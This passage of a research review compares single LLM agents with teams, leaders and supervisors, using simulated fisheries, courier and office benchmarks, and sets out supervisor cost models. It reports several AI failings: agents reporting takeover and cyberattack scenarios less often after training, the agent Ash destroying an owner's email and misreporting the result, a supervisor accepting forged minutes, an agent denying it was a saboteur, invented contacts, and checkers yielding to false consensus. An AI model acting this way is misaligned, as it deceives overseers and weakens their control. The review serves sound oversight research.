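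Some groups had no leader. Others had a fixed leader, whose instructions gave it one of four personalities, from altruistic to competitive. In the rest, each of four candidates wrote a plan every round and the other agents voted. Everyone received the winner's plan before fishing started. The leader also saw how much each agent had really caught and wrote a report for the group to discuss, but it couldn't punish anyone.

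Across all the games, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more fish than groups without leaders and survived 128.6 percent longer. Compared with fixed leaders, the gains were 16.7 and 35.47 percent. The results for eight agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to be honest, help to explain where these gains came from:

| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
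|---|---|---|
| None | 118.09 | 1.90 |
| Elected, average | 178.55 | 4.47 |
| Fixed, average of four personalities | 167.20 | 3.83 |
| Fixed and competitive | 101.20 | 1.10 |
| Fixed and prosocial (seeks a good result for everyone) | 220.62 | 5.80 |

The average for fixed leaders includes competitive leaders, whose groups emptied the lake almost at once. Elections helped mainly by avoiding such leaders, because voters preferred candidates whose plans protected the fish. Fixed leaders with good intentions did better than elected leaders did on average. A company that writes its manager's instructions can usually give the manager good intentions, as Anthropic did with Cash, so it has less need for a vote.

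The gains over having no leader may also have other causes. In the elected groups, the four candidates also fished, and an altruistic candidate took very little, while the leaderless groups had only neutral agents. A leader also provided a plan and a report based on the true catches, so part of the benefit could come from better information. Faulkner and colleagues could have tested this by giving a leaderless group the same report.

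The benefit of a leader also depended on the model. Honest groups running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lasted 5.90 rounds without a leader and 5.73 with an elected one, although the leaderless groups caught much less. Groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents with permission to deceive lasted about as long with elected leaders (3.33 rounds) as without them (3.40). Coordination is harder in groups of 20, and all the honest GPT-4.1 groups of that size without a leader collapsed in the first round, while those with elected leaders lasted 5.60 rounds on average.

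The fishery tests a problem that the Village and the office shop mostly didn't have. Its agents know the rules and can see when the lake is failing, but each of them is tempted to take too much. o3 had no such incentive to invent 93 contacts, and Cash didn't profit from approving refunds. A business could run into the fishery's problem if several specialist agents spent from one budget and each had its own sales target. A leader who reports what everyone has spent might then be worth having, although an ordinary spending limit for each agent would solve much of the same problem.

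## When does a team of agents beat a single agent in controlled tests?

In the simulated fishery, groups without a leader often failed because every agent took too much from the same lake. Agents in one business can also crowd each other, for example by chasing the same customers. A controlled test can measure how much they lose to this crowding and how much they gain or lose by working together.

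### Couriers competing for the same orders

Mao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DeliveryBench*, made that measurement with agents that work as food couriers in a simulated city. Each courier starts with $100 and an electric scooter with a half-charged battery. It looks at maps and a view of the street and picks from 10 open orders, which the simulation replaces as couriers accept them. Each delivery pays a wage, which shrinks if the food is late, and the customer's rating can add up to $3 or subtract $2. The courier pays for charging the scooter, renting a car and buying supplies. If it runs out of energy, it spends half an hour in a hospital and gets a $5 bill. Its profit is its earnings minus its spending. A run ends after two simulated hours or 300 calls to the model, whichever comes first.

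Mao and colleagues first ran each model alone in a city with 20 roads. Then they put eight copies of the model in the same city, working separately, in four pairs, in two teams of four or in one team of eight. The teams were flat, and teammates could send messages, pass orders to each other and recharge each other's scooters.

| Hourly profit per courier | Alone | Eight working separately | Four pairs | Two teams of four | One team of eight |
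|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $31.70 | $14.20 | $22.60 | $10.40 | $9.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $28.40 | $21.20 | $24.30 | $12.60 | $15.10 |
| GPT-5 | $27.30 | $20.50 | $19.50 | $8.70 | $16.50 |
| GPT-4o | $16.90 | $5.30 | $5.50 | $5.00 | $6.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | $10.10 | $4.50 | $7.00 | $8.70 | $5.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | $6.00 | $3.00 | $4.60 | $3.40 | $1.40 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | $1.40 | $1.40 | $2.00 | $1.30 | $1.50 |
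| Average of the seven | $17.40 | $10.01 | $12.21 | $7.16 | $8.11 |

A courier working alone in the city averaged $17.40 an hour in profit. When seven others joined, each working separately, the average fell by $7.39 because the couriers competed for the same 10 orders and for charging stations that serve one scooter at a time. Working in pairs raised the average by $2.20 from that level, but working in teams of four lowered it to $7.16, less than the couriers earned separately. Crowding accounts for about 72 percent of the total fall from $17.40.

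The effects of crowding and teamwork differ a lot between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from the first phase of Project Vend, lost $17.50 an hour to crowding and regained $8.40 when it worked in pairs. GPT-5 lost $6.80 to crowding and another $11.80 when it worked in teams of four.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. When Mao and colleagues repeated the solo test with two of the models, hourly profit varied by about $2.50 for one and $2.80 for the other. They also report two different figures for Qwen2.5-VL-72B working alone in this city, $10.10 and $2.30. Claude's gain from pairing is too big to dismiss as noise, but GPT-4o's gain of 20 cents isn't evidence that pairing helps.

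The table shows profit per courier, but an owner might care more about total profit. Eight Claude couriers in pairs earned a total of about $181 an hour, against $31.70 for one courier alone. The extra couriers were worth having if their profits covered the cost of running the models, which Mao and colleagues don't subtract. But eight Claude couriers in eight separate cities like this one would have earned about $254 an hour, so a business with plenty of customers would do better to spread its agents out.

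Larger teams did worse partly because their members had more requests to deal with. Some couriers dropped their own deliveries to answer a teammate. Others promised to help but didn't follow through, which left both couriers stuck. Sending a message also used one of a courier's 300 model calls.

Keeping notes helped a single courier more than teammates did. Mao and colleagues let GPT-5 and Claude practice for four simulated hours and write down what they learned, using two methods. Claude's solo profit rose from $31.70 to $40.50 with one method and $44.50 with the other, and GPT-5's rose from $27.30 to $33.20 and $36.20. One of Claude's notes resembles the procedure that Anthropic gave Claudius for checking costs before quoting a price. In it, Claude advised the courier to work out the whole distance before accepting an order and check that its energy and battery would last with at least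 40 percent to spare.

Even with notes, the agent couriers fell well short of human players. Three people, each working alone, averaged $51.50 an hour in medium-sized cities. They were much better at carrying several orders at once, while the agents tended to finish one delivery before starting the next.

### A planner for office software

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on 729 record-keeping tasks in three business systems. ServiceNow, made by the researchers' employer, handles IT requests. GitLab manages software projects, and ERPNext tracks records such as orders and invoices. Typical tasks were ordering an iPad from a company catalog or creating several records that refer to each other. After each attempt, a program checked whether the right records existed.

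In the single-agent version, the agent typed commands into a terminal to read and change the records. The other version was a simple hierarchy in which a planner explored the system and wrote a plan, and an executor carried it out. Both versions used the same model and tools.

| Model | Arrangement | ServiceNow (330 tasks) | GitLab (192) | ERPNext (207) | All tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
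| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single agent | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planner and executor | 71.5% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 74.8% | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single agent | 79.1% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Planner and executor | 79.7% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 78.8% | $1.41 |

With Sonnet, the planner raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points and the cost by 43 percent. Each overall success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. With Opus, a stronger model, the planner barely changed the overall success rate and still raised the cost.

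Over the 729 tasks, the Sonnet team completed about 15 more tasks than the single Sonnet agent and cost about $175 more, or roughly $11 for each extra task. Switching the single agent from Sonnet to Opus also cost about $11 for each extra task, but it added about 44 tasks. An owner willing to pay that price would get more tasks completed by switching to Opus than by using the Sonnet team.

Again, letting a single agent keep notes was more cost-effective than adding another agent. When Bechard and colleagues let a single Sonnet agent save what it had learned for later tasks, its success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points on ServiceNow, 1.6 on GitLab and 5.3 on ERPNext, or about 3.5 overall. The average cost per task fell from $0.56 to about $0.38 because the agent no longer had to rediscover how each system worked. The researchers ran the tasks only once, in a fixed order, so they don't treat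 the size of the gain as precise.

The planner seems to have been most useful on ERPNext, where tasks often have several steps that depend on each other. It improved on the single agent in 24 tasks there, 13 of which the researchers had labeled hard. ERPNext also has some misleading settings. For example, so_required sounds as if it makes a sales order compulsory, but turning it on allows invoices without one. A planner that reads the system's definitions before anyone changes a record is more likely to notice such things. Opus apparently explored enough on its own, and Bechard and colleagues conclude that the planner mainly made up for weaknesses in the model.

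Success rates can also make an agent look more dependable than it is. The ServiceNow tests had 33 types of task with 10 variants of each. The single Opus agent completed 79 percent of the tasks, but it got all 10 variants right for only 41 percent of the types, and the single Sonnet agent did so for 9 percent. This inconsistency would matter to a business that gives an agent the same chore every day. Bechard and colleagues ran this check only on single agents, so their results don't show whether a planner makes the work more consistent.

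Another of their results bears on the argument that an agent with too many tools should hand some of them to specialists. On ServiceNow, a Sonnet agent with 83 narrow tools completed only 11.5 percent of the tasks. Many tasks were impossible with those tools, but even on the tasks they covered, it completed only 24.2 percent. When Bechard and colleagues replaced all 83 with one general tool that could send any request to the system, the agent completed 72.6 percent of the full set without help from specialists. A tool this general can also do more damage, so the business would have to limit what the agent's account can change.

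### A company chart for answering questions

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organizes its agents in three layers, which makes it more like a company than a planner paired with an executor. In the top layer, agents titled chief executive, chief technology officer and chief operating officer plan the work and decide how much effort to put into it. In the middle layer, a drafter writes an answer, a reviewer looks for mistakes, and a specialist sometimes helps with the hard parts. In the last layer, one agent puts the answer into the required form and another checks its format.

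For comparison, Wang and colleagues put almost the same agents into a flat team, where they discussed each question as equals for up to three rounds. They also tested a single agent. The questions were about written passages. MuSR uses long stories such as murder mysteries, MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that its passages don't answer.

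| Test | Model | Single agent | Flat team | Hierarchy | Hierarchy's tokens compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 | 4.1 times |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 4.5 times |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 | 5.2 times |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 4.5 times |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 | 4.5 times |
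| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 | 5.6 times |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 | 7.1 times |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 | 7.8 times |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 | 21.6 times |

The hierarchy beat the single agent in all nine comparisons and the flat team in seven. It also used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens than the flat team, presumably because fewer agents took part in each exchange. Someone who had already decided to use eight agents would have good reason to prefer the hierarchy.

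The evidence against the single agent is weaker, because the hierarchy used at least four times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues didn't give the single agent a matching token budget, for instance by letting it draft, review and revise its own answer. The closest they came was testing a version of the hierarchy that used fewer tokens. On MuSiQue with Llama 3.1 8B, it used only about 38 percent more tokens than the single agent and still did clearly better. This comparison is fairer, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and a planner also helped the weaker model more in the office tests.

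The scoring may also have hurt the single agent. MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 answers are scored by how many words they share with the expected answer. If the expected answer is "1958" and the agent replies "It passed in 1958", the reply is correct, but only one of its four words matches. Its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. An agent assigned to put answers into the required form can raise this score without any better reasoning. The flat team also had that agent and didn't get the same benefit, though the agent may have had less influence there as one of several contributors.

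The hierarchy did learn to decline some questions it couldn't answer. In its default setting, it declined between 19 and 37 percent of the SQuAD 2.0 questions with no answer in the passage, while the flat teams declined at most 3 percent and the single agents answered all of them. The same habit would have helped Claudius when customers asked for prices it hadn't looked up. But these tests give the agents all the information they need, and nobody tries to talk them into a bad answer.

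### What a handoff costs

The office tests and the OrgAgent results both suggest that a team's benefit depends on the task and the model. Some theorists have tried to specify when a team should help. The simplest argument against teams comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), who found that single agents outperformed teams on multi-hop reasoning when both had the same thinking budget. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) explains this argument and then models when it fails.

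Suppose one agent has a long history H of its work and sends a second agent a summary M written only from H. By the data processing inequality, M can't contain more information than H does about the right answer Y. In symbols, I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;H), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a customer mentioned her budget in an early message and the summary leaves it out, the second agent can't recover it from the summary. The first agent could also work from its own summary, so having the full history should never leave it worse off than the second.

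That conclusion assumes that an agent makes perfect use of everything in its context window, which real models don't do. Backlund and Petersson found that GPT-4o mini sold less in Vending-Bench when they gave it more of its own history to read. Tran and Kiela tested the assumption by hiding or replacing parts of the single agent's context, and the team outperformed it when enough of the context was damaged.

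Anchan and Sen treat this as a trade-off between two risks. A single agent faces an attention tax, meaning that each step becomes riskier as its context fills up. A team that divides the work faces a handoff tax, which is the extra risk of failure when an agent starts from a summary rather than the full history. The handoff tax excludes the benefit of a shorter context, which they count separately. The team does better when the attention tax it avoids is larger than the handoff tax.

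Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary for the next agent takes 300. They measure the risk of each step as the negative logarithm of its chance of success, because risks measured this way can be added together over a long task. A small risk is nearly equal to the chance of failure, so 0.02 means about 2 percent. The risk of a step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context, and each handoff adds 0.02. They chose these numbers to be plausible and didn't measure them.

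At the first transaction, the single agent has 1,400 tokens in its context and a risk of 0.009. By the 22nd it has 9,800 tokens and a risk of 0.051, and by the 100th its chance of failing on that step is about 19 percent. If a new agent takes over after every transaction, each one has 1,700 tokens in its context, made up of the instructions, a summary and one transaction. Its risk is 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff, however long the ledger is.

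The single agent's risk first exceeds 0.0305 at the 12th transaction. By then the team has made 10 handoffs that added more risk than they avoided, and it needs about as many worthwhile ones to make up for them. Anchan and Sen give the break-even length as 2(h + λs) / (λk), where h is the handoff tax, λ is the extra risk per token, s is the length of the summary and k is the number of tokens that each step adds. Here that is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002, or 21.5, so the team wins from 22 transactions onward. With a handoff tax of 0.05, it would win only from 52.

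Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. Anchan and Sen also work out the best number of steps for each agent, which for long tasks is the square root of 2h / (λk), or about 4.5 in this example. Their formulas give the following chances of getting a whole ledger right:

| Transactions | Single agent | New agent for every transaction | New agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
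| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |

With a new agent for every five transactions, the team already matches the single agent at 10 transactions and is well ahead at 20. The table assumes that the loss from a handoff is the same whether the next agent does one step or five. But a summary for a longer shift may leave out more of what the next agent needs, which would make longer shifts less attractive than they look here.

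Anchan and Sen also tested the model on a real ledger task with one language model. They measured how quickly a single agent's accuracy fell and how much a handoff reduced accuracy, and used both to predict that a team of agents handling five steps each would start to beat a single agent at about 10 transactions. The team did win at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. Anchan and Sen didn't test ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover point is unconfirmed.

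In this model, the benefit comes from starting with a fresh context, so a business might not need a second agent to get it. A single agent that clears its context and continues from its own notes incurs the same handoff tax and avoids the same attention tax. The agents in the AI Village already work this way.

Claudius did one long job for weeks, and under this model such jobs are better divided. Clothius took over the merchandise requests, but Cash took over none of Claudius's customers. By this reasoning, Cash added handoffs without shortening Claudius's context, and could make up for them only by catching mistakes.

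Anchan and Sen cite other results showing that performance depends heavily on how the work is divided. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer beat six automatically designed teams in nearly every test, often for less than a tenth of the cost. But when an expert divided up a task with a lot of material to read, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step puzzle without an error by giving each agent a single step and having several agents vote on it. This method suits a puzzle with fixed rules because each agent needs to know very little about the earlier steps.

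Nobody can yet reliably predict whether a team will beat a single agent on a new task. Kim and colleagues, who compared single agents with four kinds of team, tried to write a formula for when extra agents help. According to Anchan and Sen, its cross-validated R² was 0.37, which means it explained roughly 37 percent of the variation in results not used to fit it. An owner would learn more by trying both a single agent and a team on a sample of the shop's own work.

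### Training a whole organization

All the teams so far used models that were told to act as managers, reviewers or teammates but had mostly been trained to work alone. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as an organization and compared it with the same model working alone.

The organization starts with a CEO agent, which reads the task, decides which roles to fill and hires up to eight specialist agents. It can fire them and hire others later. All the agents run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read. They share files and a message board similar to Slack, and any agent can look up everything a teammate has done.

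Zarov and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. They gave every agent the same reward for the organization's overall result, regardless of its individual contribution. They also set a time limit, so agents working in parallel could earn more before it ran out. The training covered 147 kinds of task.

The trained organization with eight specialists beat the trained model working alone on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score over all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. It scored 39.0 percent on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 percent for the single model, and 42.5 percent on a test of financial work, compared with 38.1 percent. Its advantage was largest on knowledge work that the agents could divide up, and it had no advantage on programming.

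The organization also used far more tokens than one agent normally would. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent think for as many tokens as the organization used, it achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Eight agents working independently, with a selector choosing among their answers, did about as well as the organization. So most of the improvement came from using more tokens, as Anthropic had found with its research agents.

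The organization's clearest advantage was speed. By the researchers' calculations, it reached a similar score about three times as fast as the single agent with the long thinking time, and nearly twice as fast as the eight independent agents. It started slowly on long tasks because it had to plan and hire first, but it overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours. The speed could help a business with a deadline, such as Vendo when dozens of conference orders arrived at once, but a shop that gets a few requests an hour would gain little from it.

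The training mattered as well as the structure. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same organization without this training, each did worse on 12 of the 16 tests than it did alone. Anthropic similarly created the chain of command between Cash and Claudius with instructions rather than training.

During training, the organizations began to look more like companies. In software projects, the share of new hires that led other agents rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent, and the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. Early on, most plans gave each agent a different part of the software. Later, about half set up a sequence of building, testing and reviewing. Nobody told the agents to do this, so the training must have favored it. That doesn't make it the best arrangement for a shop, because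 the agents' reward depended on finishing tasks before a deadline, with no penalty for using extra tokens.

The agents also became less likely to tell people about problems. Zarov and colleagues tested the model at several points in training with three scenarios in which something was going wrong. None of the agents took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 percent of those in the role of engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But as training went on, they reported the takeover and the cyberattack to humans less and less often. In the scenario with the doctored report, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered.

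An owner who hears about trouble mainly from the agents would have reason to worry about the decline in reporting. Zarov and colleagues suspect it happened because the training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the organization. They haven't tested that explanation, but they plan to try rewarding such reports.

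## Why does a supervising agent miss the mistakes it was added to catch?

The organizations that Zarov and colleagues trained came to review their own work more often, but a review helps only if the reviewer notices the mistake and sticks to its objection. Cash often failed to do either. It approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it denied, and it accepted forged board minutes that it had at first refused to recognize.

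### What a supervisor is worth

Suppose the worker makes a bad decision on a fraction e of its requests, and the supervisor misses a fraction m of those bad decisions. Then a fraction e × m of all requests go wrong despite the supervisor. If each bad decision it stops would have cost the shop L dollars, it saves e(1 − m)L per request. But it also refuses a fraction f of the good deals, each of which would have earned the shop G dollars, and it costs c dollars per request to run. Its value per request is therefore

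e(1 − m)L − f(1 − e)G − c.

With invented values of e = 0.1, L = $10, f = 0.05, G = $3 and c = $0.20, the worker makes 100 bad decisions in 1,000 requests. A supervisor that misses 20 percent of them stops 80 and saves $800. It also refuses 45 good deals, which loses $135, and costs $200 to run. The shop gains $465, or about $0.47 a request. A supervisor that misses 80 percent saves $200 but still loses $335 to refused deals and running costs, so the shop loses about $0.14 a request. With these numbers, the supervisor has to catch just over a third of the bad decisions to break even.

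A supervisor is less useful when the worker makes fewer mistakes. If the worker gets only 2 percent of requests wrong, even a supervisor that catches every mistake saves the shop at most $200 per 1,000 requests and costs it $347 in refused deals and running costs, a net loss of about $0.15 a request. This agrees with Backlund's remark that Claudius needed a strict boss less once its prices improved.

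The miss rate also depends on how often the worker can ask. Suppose the supervisor approves a bad request 20 percent of the time, and the worker can ask up to five times. If each answer is independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The supervisor would then block only about a third of bad requests, and the extra reviews would add to its cost. Cash and Claudius discussed the same customers repeatedly, so counting only Cash's first answers would probably understate how much got through.

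A supervisor can miss many mistakes for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. It may run on the same model as the worker, get all its information from the worker, or give way when others agree with each other.

### Mistakes that models have in common

If a worker and its supervisor each misjudged 10 percent of requests and their mistakes were independent, the supervisor would miss about 10 percent of the worker's bad decisions, and about one request in 100 would go wrong. If they always made the same mistakes, the supervisor would miss all of them, and ten in 100 would go wrong.

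*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

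Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

The researchers then used the most accurate model from each company or design as a judge, which marked an answer right if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated stronger models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A supervising agent can fail in both ways. m rises when it shares the worker's mistakes, and f rises when it is wrong where the worker is right. A shop that puts an old, cheap model in charge of a newer one may therefore get a supervisor that mostly refuses good deals.

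In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) gave the judges a task closer to a supervisor's. They had 39 models write answers to 8,707 hard questions, and nine judge models, without an answer key, decided whether each answer was right. The researchers measured the 39 models' actual accuracy by having them answer the same questions as multiple choice.

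Goel and colleagues measured how alike two models are by how much more often they agree than chance would predict. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91 percent, their score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined this score to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to include each model's confidence.

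All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Differences in accuracy explain part of this, since weaker models tend to be less like a strong judge. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

One of their examples gives a rough idea of m. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, which had answered only 41 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If the smaller model's written answers were no more accurate than that, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong ones, a miss rate of at least 51 percent. It accepted 67 percent of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, an unrelated model with 51 percent accuracy, so by the same reasoning its miss rate there was at least 33 percent.

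The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. They also point out that better models make mistakes that are harder for people to find, so people will rely more on AI checkers as those checkers become less independent. But the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, and the study can't show that similarity itself makes a judge lenient.

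Neither study tested the weakness that hurt the office shop most, eagerness to please, which Anthropic suspects came from the model's training. Other companies also train their models to be helpful assistants, so a supervisor built on another company's model might have different knowledge but still tend to grant a request that comes with a sad story about a late order.

### Reports that the supervisor can't check

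Even a perfect model would miss a mistake that doesn't appear in anything it reads. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) includes this among the basic risks of using several agents, since each one decides on incomplete information. In a hierarchy, the worker often decides what the supervisor sees.

Suppose Claudius sends Cash 100 requests that all read "the customer was promised a discount", and 10 of those promises were never made. Cash can't tell the requests apart. If it approves them all, it misses every bad one and refuses no good ones, so m = 1 and f = 0. If it refuses them all, m = 0 and f = 1. If it approves half at random, both are 0.5. Whatever it does, m + f = 1 on average. With the same hypothetical costs as before, approving everything loses the shop $0.20 a request, the cost of running Cash, and refusing everything loses $1.90. So a supervisor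 with no information of its own loses the least money by approving everything. Some of Cash's leniency may have been a reasonable response to knowing so little.

Agents also report doing things they haven't done. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents email accounts, files and access to Discord, a messaging service, and then tried to trick them. One agent, Ash, reset its owner's email system at another person's request to protect a secret, and reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then responded to the next person who spoke to it. A supervisor that read only Ash's reports would have thought both matters were settled.

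An agent's notes can have the same effect even if nothing in them was false when written. Kozobarich explains that when agents in the AI Village repeatedly summarize their notes, a conclusion such as "I verified before reporting" can remain while the doubts and gaps behind it disappear. The next agent or supervisor to read the note can't tell whether the check was thorough or careless.

Asking for confirmation helps a supervisor only if the answer comes from a source that the problem hasn't affected. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over his email and Discord accounts. Both agents recognized a trick and refused to cooperate. They then asked Andy's Discord account, which replied "I am still me, your creator", and they accepted this as proof. An impostor who controlled the account would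 have said the same. The agents then compared notes on Discord, and one called their agreement "good redundancy".

Doug and Mira reached the right conclusion, but if the email had been true, both would have been wrong for the same reason. In the terms used above, their m for a stolen Discord account was close to 1, and having two agents didn't lower it. They also rejected every other proof of identity the researcher offered, which was sensible with an impostor but would have left an owner who had really lost his accounts with no way to regain access.

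The same two agents did better when each had seen something the other hadn't. Another researcher, Natalie, separately asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira did it. When the agents later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that Natalie had made the same request of it and seemed to be testing what she could get them to reveal. Mira decided to stop carrying out such requests from her. Doug was useful as a checker because it had dealt with Natalie itself and didn't have to rely on Mira's account.

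### Giving way to agreement

A supervisor can also have the right answer and then abandon it. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) studies how easily this happens and compares it to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

Researchers tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then saw a conversation in which other agents argued for a particular wrong answer. In one version, the other agents had no special roles and supported each other with plausible but false evidence. In the other, five agents had different roles. One proposed the wrong answer, one added invented details, one pointed out that everybody agreed, one spoke as an expert, and one expressed doubt before letting the others convince it.

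| Model | Wrong when alone | Wrong after a group without roles | Wrong after a group with roles | Right answers abandoned after the group with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 45.9% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 74.8% | 68.7% |

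Suppose a supervisor would miss 20 percent of bad decisions by its own judgment, and drops its correct objections 56 percent of the time, as GPT-4o did with the second kind of group. It then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.56, or 65 percent, of bad decisions, and its value in the earlier example falls from $0.47 a request to about $0.02.

A shop's supervisor usually hears from one worker, not five, but even one agent had a large effect. When a single other agent argued for the wrong answer, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku abandoned about 37 percent of their right answers. With seven agents, they abandoned roughly 56 percent. Groups of agents with roles had the most influence at six members. With nine or more, the models became suspicious and did better than they had alone.

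Xu and colleagues also tested whether the false belief lasted. They asked the model again, giving it only a summary of the conversation. When the group had no roles, GPT-5 abandoned 3 percent of its right answers in this test, compared with 27 percent during the conversation. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly improved, and Llama 3.1 8B got much worse. The results for groups with roles are hard to trust. The paper reports that GPT-5 abandoned only 1.7 percent of its right answers, which could have raised its error rate to about 19 percent at most, but it gives the error rate as 39.3 percent.

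Those conversations were artificial, and all the other agents were wrong on purpose, but agents in ordinary teams do something similar. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classifies what went wrong in 3,211 failed runs on tasks such as medical questions, coding and finance. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents first saw each other's answers, and some teams dropped a correct answer because only a minority supported it. The paper covers failed runs, so its figures don't show how often discussion corrects a team that started out wrong.

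In the AI Village, agents from rival companies all believed in o3's invented list of 93 contacts, so using different models doesn't prevent agents from accepting each other's mistakes. Written records may not prevent it either. In the Village's game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied it when Claude Opus 4.5 noticed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced logs showing when the message was sent, but Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat. Kozobarich reports that other agents began to doubt the logs, and that the agent that had been right apologized for "amplifying unverified information".

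### Would a different model be a better checker?

Tests on newer models give mixed results on whether using a supervisor model from another company avoids shared blind spots. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares the errors of AI judges that choose the better of two answers. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. (At 0, two judges' errors are unrelated, and at 1 they always occur together.) The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anybody can download, was only 0.07. The open-weight judges were less accurate than the leading models on this test, but nearly as accurate on another test about safety.

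The effect on a shop depends on both the correlation and the supervisor's own accuracy. If the supervisor judges a fraction s of requests wrongly and its errors have a correlation of ρ with the worker's, then

m = s + ρ√(s(1 − s)(1 − e) / e).

When the two agents are equally accurate, this simplifies to m = e + ρ(1 − e). The table uses the correlations above, although judging pairs of answers isn't the same as judging discounts. The values for e, L, G and c are the invented ones from earlier, and f is calculated from the supervisor's error rate.

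| Supervisor (invented error rates) | Judges wrongly | Error correlation with the worker | Misses bad decisions (m) | Refuses good deals (f) | Value per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that makes identical mistakes | 10% | 1 | 100% | 0% | −$0.20 |
| Leading model from another company | 10% | 0.42 | 48% | 6% | $0.17 |
| Equally accurate open-weight model | 10% | 0.07 | 16% | 9% | $0.39 |
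| Less accurate open-weight model | 25% | 0.07 | 34% | 24% | −$0.19 |

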